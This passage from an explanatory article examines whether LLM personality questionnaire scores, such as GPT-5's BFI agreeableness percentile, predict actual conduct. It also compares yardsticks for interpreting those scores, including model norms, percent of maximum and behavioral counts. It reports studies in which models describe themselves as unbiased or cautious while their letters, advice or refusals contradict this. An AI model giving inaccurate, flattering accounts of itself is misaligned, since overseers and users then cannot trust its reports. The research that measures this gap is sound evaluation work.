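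Models with lower prejudice scores tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. Within model families, larger models often scored lower on racism in the questionnaire but showed more bias in their recommendations.

The researchers suggest that an item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safeguards, whereas an ordinary request for a letter doesn't. If so, training has taught these models to reject prejudiced statements more thoroughly than it has taught them to treat people equally. The models' sexism and racism scores correlated at .47, much as human research would predict, so the agreement between questionnaires did not reveal this gap.

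Prejudice is an extreme case, because developers have strong reasons to train models on statements about it. A questionnaire item about being helpful is less likely to trigger a safeguard. The result still shows that a model can describe itself in reassuring terms while its conduct contradicts that description.

### Items written for models

The Big Five may not suit language models, so Contreras used a questionnaire about the models' own habits. Its five scales cover responsiveness to the user, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To compare the scores with conduct, each model answered 20 ordinary requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 human raters rated 300 of them.

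The table compares two sets of correlations across the models. If people could not tell the models apart, both columns would be near zero.

| Habit | Self-description and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .51 |

Human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were more guarded, meaning more cautious and more likely to refuse an ambiguous request. The models' own descriptions did not predict these ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

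Verbosity is a partial exception, but the plausible range for its correlation runs from −.18 to .70, and self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). The self-rating may reflect how much unrequested material a model adds, such as disclaimers and offers of further help.

Contreras suggests that caution carries more moral weight than wordiness, so training may push models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. People's self-ratings tend to match observers' ratings most closely on traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame. If the same holds for models, they are unlikely to describe their own agreeableness and conscientiousness accurately, because both traits are flattering.

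How well self-descriptions matched observers' ratings also depended on who the observers were. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A company that checked its model's self-description against another model's ratings could conclude that the questionnaire worked. Contreras treats the difference between the two correlations as suggestive, because it comes from only 25 models and a single uncorrected test.

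Question format may explain part of the gap between self-description and conduct. Contreras also wrote short scenarios about the same habits, each with four possible responses. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items, with an average correlation of −.07. A model may therefore describe itself differently on a rating form than in other kinds of question, regardless of how it treats users.

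### Advice in matched scenarios

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared more closely matched measures of self-description and conduct. For their framework, STAR, they rewrote questionnaire items about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one beginning "I recommend that when a person is upset at someone, they should try to…".

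They then turned 155 such claims into 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. Each dilemma had one action that supported the claim and one that opposed it. Three people checked that the actions matched the claim, and ten others chose the action they thought was better. The 25 models answered in their own words but had to recommend one action, and another model classified the recommendation.

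Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale. Yet in dilemmas that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings also poorly predicted which models gave more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice.

In one dilemma, a user had five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

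The self-ratings and choices in the impulsiveness result don't necessarily contradict each other, because they use different scales. A self-rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't imply that someone will choose the cautious action in most dilemmas, especially when the dilemmas were selected because people disagreed about them. Some people who call themselves cautious might also favor the impulsive action half the time. The published comparison doesn't relate annotators' choices to their own self-ratings, so it can't show how large the mismatch is by human standards.

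### Why weak correlations don't settle the level

Most of these studies test whether models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower scores, but a percentile also compares models with human adults. If assistants are all about equally considerate, the correlation between their scores and their behavior will be weak, however considerate they are compared with people.

Psychologists call this problem restricted range. Suppose that self-rated agreeableness and considerate conduct have a correlation of r among people, and that the spread of self-ratings among models is u times the human spread. If the relationship is otherwise the same, and the other influences on conduct vary as much as they do among people, the correlation among models is

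r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = .30 and u = 0.3, r′ is .09, which happens to equal the average correlation that Contreras found. So a link as strong as is typical in humans could appear close to zero in a group of similar models.

STAR provides direct evidence that assistants recommend similar actions. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer to each dilemma from each of ten models in different series. Even when people were evenly split, an average of more than 83 percent of the models' answers favored the same action. There were therefore few differences in advice that the models' self-ratings could have predicted.

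Restricted range is a weaker explanation for Contreras's results. That study deliberately covered habits on which models differ, and the human ratings showed stable differences, most clearly in guardedness. Models may vary far less in kindness. Contreras's correlations are therefore good evidence that self-descriptions are a poor way to choose the less guarded of two assistants, but they provide little evidence about whether assistants in general are as agreeable as their self-descriptions indicate.

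Comparing statements within one model works even if models don't differ from each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked whether a model's recommendations followed a claim about advice more closely when the model endorsed that claim more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative in some models. This counts against the idea that a model can accurately report its own tendencies. Its average score could still be about right, because errors on individual items can cancel out.

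A strong correlation wouldn't settle the level either, because it would be the same if every model overstated its kindness by the same amount.

### Comparing people and models on the same conduct

To compare a model's trait level with people's, researchers need to give both the same behavioral measure. STAR comes closest, because people and models judged the same dilemmas. Taubenfeld and colleagues emphasize that even strong models often depart from a clear human consensus. When 80 to 90 percent of annotators agreed, the larger models agreed with the majority a little over 80 percent of the time.

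But a randomly chosen annotator would also side with the majority only 80 to 90 percent of the time in those dilemmas. By that standard, the larger models' advice was about as conventional as one person's. The smaller models were often close to chance. This compares levels of agreement and doesn't depend on any correlation between models.

It still can't validate a percentile, because that requires questionnaire scores and conduct from the same people. With both, researchers could calculate how people with a given score usually behave and see whether a model with that score behaves similarly. If both measures are in standard deviations from the human mean, the prediction is

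expected conduct = r × questionnaire score

GPT-5's agreeableness score was 0.85 standard deviations above the human mean, or about the 80th percentile. If agreeableness correlated at .30 with considerate replies among people, those who shared GPT-5's score would average 0.85 × .30 = 0.26 standard deviations above the mean in conduct, or about the 60th percentile. GPT-5 would therefore match the typical conduct of people with its score if it were more considerate than about 60 percent of people. For conscientiousness, where GPT-5 scored at the 94th percentile, the same correlation gives an expected rank in conduct of about the 68th percentile.

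A behavioral task has to suit the trait it tests. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* distinguishes broad Big Five scores from narrower questions about a particular behavior. It also distinguishes answers given in the same session as the behavior from answers given in a separate one. For agreeableness, raters could compare people's and models' replies to rude or confused users without knowing which are which. Conscientiousness is harder to compare, because a model may miss an error through lack of skill and a person may miss it through fatigue.

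Even a model that passed this test might owe its conduct to the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. To find out what assistant training contributed, researchers would have to measure the base model as well. In a hypothetical case, the possible results might look like this:

| Measure | Base model | Assistant whose conduct changed | Assistant whose self-description alone changed |
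|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire percentile | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Conduct percentile | 50 | 60 | 50 |

A base model may continue a user's message instead of replying to it, so researchers would have to show it a few sample exchanges first. Polite samples could make its replies polite too. The researchers would need to vary the tone of the samples and give the same ones to the assistant, or they might mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of training.

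## Other yardsticks for a model's score

Besides ranking GPT-5's agreeableness score among human adults, researchers can compare it with other models' scores, express it as a percentage of the scale, or set the questionnaire aside and count how often GPT-5 shows a particular behavior. They can also keep the human comparison but give the people different instructions.

| Yardstick | What a reader can learn | What the reader still has to assume |
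|---|---|---|
| Model norms | Whether a model scores higher or lower than other models | The pool is sensible, and the models in it use the answer scale alike |
| Percent of maximum | How far up the scale the answers lie | The items suit a model, and the answers are unbiased |
| Criterion-referenced score | How often a model does a specified thing | The test situations resemble real use, and the count is sound |
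| People making a good impression | Whether a model describes itself more favorably than people who want to impress | The items work alike in models and people |
| People answering as an ideal assistant | How closely a model's self-description fits what people want | People roughly agree on the ideal |

### Model norms

Human percentiles can be too coarse for a company choosing between chatbots. On BFI agreeableness, Sakai and colleagues report means of 4.24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Among human adults, a score of 4.24 is at the 79th percentile and 4.27 is at the 80th.

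Model norms are reference scores from a pool of models instead of people. Assistants tend to score alike, so the same difference looks bigger in such a pool. If the pool had a mean of 4.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, GPT-3.5 Turbo would be at the 66th percentile and the other two at the 76th. That gap would mean very little, though, because the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.05 over the 20 runs. Using human norms therefore doesn't obscure a clear difference in agreeableness, and it does separate the models on conscientiousness, where GPT-4o is at the 78th percentile and GPT-5 at the 94th.

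The advantage of model norms is that distortions shared by all the models cancel out. If every model in the pool describes itself half an answer step too favorably, their ranks stay the same.

Ranking a model against other models doesn't show whether they all score high or low. On the questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest of 25 models on deference. Its score was only 1.98 out of 5, so it still mostly rejected deferential descriptions of itself.

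Researchers already compare models with one another in simple ways. Shao and colleagues show how far each of their nine models departs from the group's average. Contreras gave 25 models the 44-item BFI and plotted their scores as z-scores within that group. Contreras's article doesn't include each model's raw means, which are needed to calculate a human percentile, so anyone who wants to rank a model among both humans and models would have to calculate the means from the released answers.

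### Which models belong in the pool

Nobody has defined the population of language models that a pool should represent. Meyer and colleagues included nearly every suitable open model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and added ten proprietary ones. Contreras picked 25 models from 17 developers for variety. Both pools count every model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

Another problem is that near-duplicate models in the pool can shift other models' percentiles. On Contreras's responsiveness scale, the three Claude models have the top three scores, and GPT-5.4 scores higher than 19 of the other 24 models (79 percent). If the pool included only one Claude model, GPT-5.4 would score higher than 19 of the other 22 (86 percent) with the same answers.

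Keeping one model per family isn't a safe rule either. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite clearly differed. The pool of models can also affect which items form a scale. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models and repeated the factor analysis, the verbosity factor changed considerably.

New releases change the ranks too. GPT-5.4 would fall from the 79th percentile to the 66th on responsiveness if five new models joined Contreras's pool and all scored above it. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the pool and stating its date, but models are released so quickly that a fixed pool would soon be out of date.

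Response bias can also affect a model's score. In Contreras's BFI data, the models averaged 3.89 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.26 on the reverse-keyed ones after recoding, which suggests an average agreement bias of about 0.3. Cronbach's alpha for the full scale was only .17, so Contreras scored extraversion from the forward-keyed items alone, which had an alpha of .93. But a forward-only score includes all of the agreement bias, which can also raise alpha.

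Among Meyer and colleagues' 56 models, bias accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in extraversion scores. The share is probably lower in Contreras's pool, which has few small models. But the models that rank highest on extraversion there may still just be the ones that agree most readily.

Balanced keying would remove this bias from the ranks, but the remaining differences may be small, like the 3 percent of variation that Zierahn and colleagues found between models. Shao and colleagues detected differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 scales, with agreeableness and conscientiousness among the clearest. These results can both be right, because a model's repeated runs are so similar that even small differences between models are detectable. Such differences may still be too small to matter to someone choosing a chatbot.

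### Looking at patterns instead of totals

Models with similar total scores can still judge individual items differently. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for such differences by asking ten open models to rate 107,083 single words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or masculine each word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for about 74.9 million ratings in total.

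They split every rating into five parts:

rating = overall mean + shared view of the word + model's offset + model's own view of the word + noise

For example, suppose ratings of how closely words relate to morality average 3.0. Across models, "promise" averages 2.0 points higher than that, and one model's ratings average 0.5 points higher than the others'. That model's expected rating for "promise" is 5.5. If its actual ratings average 4.8 over many repetitions, the 0.7-point shortfall is specific to how that model rates that word. With a single rating, this difference would be indistinguishable from noise.

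On average, the shared view explained 32.1 percent of the variation and the models' own views explained 16.9 percent. Offsets and noise made up the rest. The share for own views ranged from 4.8 percent for how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for its association with men or women. In simulated data where models had no views of their own, the same method attributed less than 0.033 percent of the variation to such views, so chance can't explain the result.

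A model's views also followed a pattern across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff used a model's views on 13 scales to predict its views on the fourteenth. These predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variation as predictions from other models' views.

This is good evidence that models differ in more than their answering habits. It doesn't give a better way to rank them on agreeableness, because an ordinary trait score measures the part that Kriegmair and Wulff set aside. A more considerate model would agree more with every forward-keyed agreeableness item, and their method would include that in the offset, along with any bias toward agreeing. The "shared view" is also only the consensus of ten open models. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model's own views of words predict its behavior.

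### Percent of the maximum

A percent-of-maximum score needs no comparison group at all. It gives the position of a score between the lowest and highest possible values:

percent of maximum = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

GPT-5's percent of maximum for agreeableness is 100 × (4.27 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 81.8. The human BFI figures that Sakai and colleagues used were originally in this form. The table gives the percent of maximum for all three models, with the human percentile in brackets.

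| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 89.5 (82nd) | 92.0 (86th) | 92.3 (86th) | 74.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 76.5 (76th) | 78.0 (78th) | 92.3 (94th) | 63.8 |
| Extraversion | 69.5 (75th) | 53.8 (49th) | 52.5 (46th) | 54.5 |
| Agreeableness | 81.0 (79th) | 81.8 (80th) | 81.8 (80th) | 66.5 |
| Neuroticism | 24.0 (11th) | 24.5 (11th) | 27.8 (15th) | 51.0 |

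For agreeableness, the percentage of the maximum score and the percentile are close only by coincidence, and readers could easily confuse them. On openness, GPT-5 gets 92.3 percent of the maximum score but ranks at the 86th percentile, because people score high on openness too.

A percent of maximum stays the same when the norm sample changes, but it depends heavily on the items. It is much easier to agree with "I am sometimes kind" than with "I am always kind", so a scale of mild statements produces higher scores. An 82 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 has 82 percent of all possible agreeableness. Answering habits also affect the score. A respondent who always picks the neutral option gets 50, and one who strongly agrees with every BFI agreeableness item gets 56.

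Researchers can reveal such habits by reporting two scores per scale, one from the forward-keyed items and one from the reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues rescaled both scores for each model to run from 0 to 1 and plotted the gap between them. Across their personality and risk scales, the average gap was about twice as wide for open models as for proprietary ones.

### Counting what a model does

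A criterion-referenced score measures how often a model does a specified thing. A learner passes a driving test, for example, by making few enough mistakes, however well other learners drive. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its reception desk could test it on 200 messages from rude or frightened patients and count the considerate replies. The hospital would learn more from a count of 190 than from an agreeableness percentile.

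Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with people's preferences, without using questionnaire scores. They sampled 20 replies from each model to each of their dilemmas and calculated how often the model recommended the action that showed a given trait, such as empathy. They reported this rate alongside the share of ten people who preferred the same action.

The rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Taubenfeld and colleagues told models to commit to one action, as a user who insists on a clear answer might. A model that normally lays out both options could behave quite differently without that instruction. The number of dilemmas matters more than the number of replies to each one. Even where people were evenly divided, a model's 20 replies usually agreed more than 90 percent of the time, so the later replies added little information. The human shares are also imprecise,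 since a share of 50 percent among ten people has a standard error of about 16 points.

A count can also fail to measure what it is supposed to. Contreras counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I cannot", and expected the counts to rise with people's ratings of how guarded each model seemed. The correlation was −.42, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded. Contreras thinks the phrase list mostly picked up polite deflections. Word counts did better, correlating at .44 with people's ratings of verbosity. Researchers should check any automatic count against human ratings before reporting it.

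### Giving the people different instructions

The adults in the BFI norms had little to gain from describing themselves favorably. An assistant's role is arguably closer to a job applicant's, so people told to make a good impression might be a fairer comparison group. Speer and colleagues estimate that such people score 0.99 standard deviations higher on traits that suit the situation. If their agreeableness scores were that much higher than the norms, with the same spread, GPT-5 would be at the 44th percentile of this group, which means it describes itself about as favorably as an ordinary person who is trying to impress.

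Speer and colleagues measured how far faking moves people's scores, and Okada and colleagues did the same for models. Measuring that shift is different from ranking a model's ordinary score among the scores of people who want to impress.

Researchers could instead ask people to fill in the questionnaire as an ideal AI assistant would. People and models would then both be describing an AI assistant, and an item about parties would be equally awkward for both. The best score would be close to the average of people's answers, and a model that scored far above that average on agreeableness could be too agreeable for most people.

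A single average might also hide disagreement, since a programmer and a lonely pensioner may want different assistants. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people a related question, namely which action was preferable in each dilemma, but those people were judging what a user should do, not how an assistant should describe itself. Even if a model's score matched the ideal, that would only show how the model describes itself.

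### A worked report of one score

GPT-5's agreeableness score shows what a careful report could contain. The details come from Sakai and colleagues' article, except for the calculations and the description of the norm sample.

| Detail | GPT-5's BFI agreeableness |
|---|---|
| Raw mean | 4.27 out of 5 (81.8 percent of maximum) |
| Runs | 20, with a standard deviation of 0.18 |
| Forward and reverse means | Not given with the scale score |
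| Prompt | Items in sequence, each requiring a number from 1 to 5 |
| Language | Not named in the methods section (the supplement has the full prompt) |
| Settings | Minimal reasoning effort and low verbosity |
| Unanswered items | None in the final data, because the researchers repeated an item until they got a valid number |
| Norm sample | 132,515 adults aged 21 to 60 who took the BFI online, with a mean of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.72 |
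| Percentile | 80th, from the normal curve |

Sakai and colleagues also tried the other reasoning settings and found that the averages hardly changed, so the score depends less on the choice of setting. It would help to know how many items were repeated, because a model that often failed to give a valid answer at first may not have treated the items as applying to it.

Without the forward and reverse means, the score can't be corrected exactly for agreement bias, but the possible corrections are limited. Correcting for the largest possible bias toward agreement would lower the score to 4.18, and correcting for the largest possible bias toward disagreement would raise it to 4.34. Assuming that the norm sample has no agreement bias on average, the corrected percentile is between the 76th and the 83rd.

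Nothing in the table reveals whether the answers were candid, and GPT-5 can produce almost any BFI score on request, as Han and colleagues found. A summary should therefore describe the answers, without calling GPT-5 agreeable or predicting how it will treat users:

"GPT-5's answers to the BFI agreeableness items averaged 4.27 out of 5 across 20 runs with one prompt. That is higher than the scores of roughly 80 percent of a large sample of adults who took the questionnaire online around 2000."
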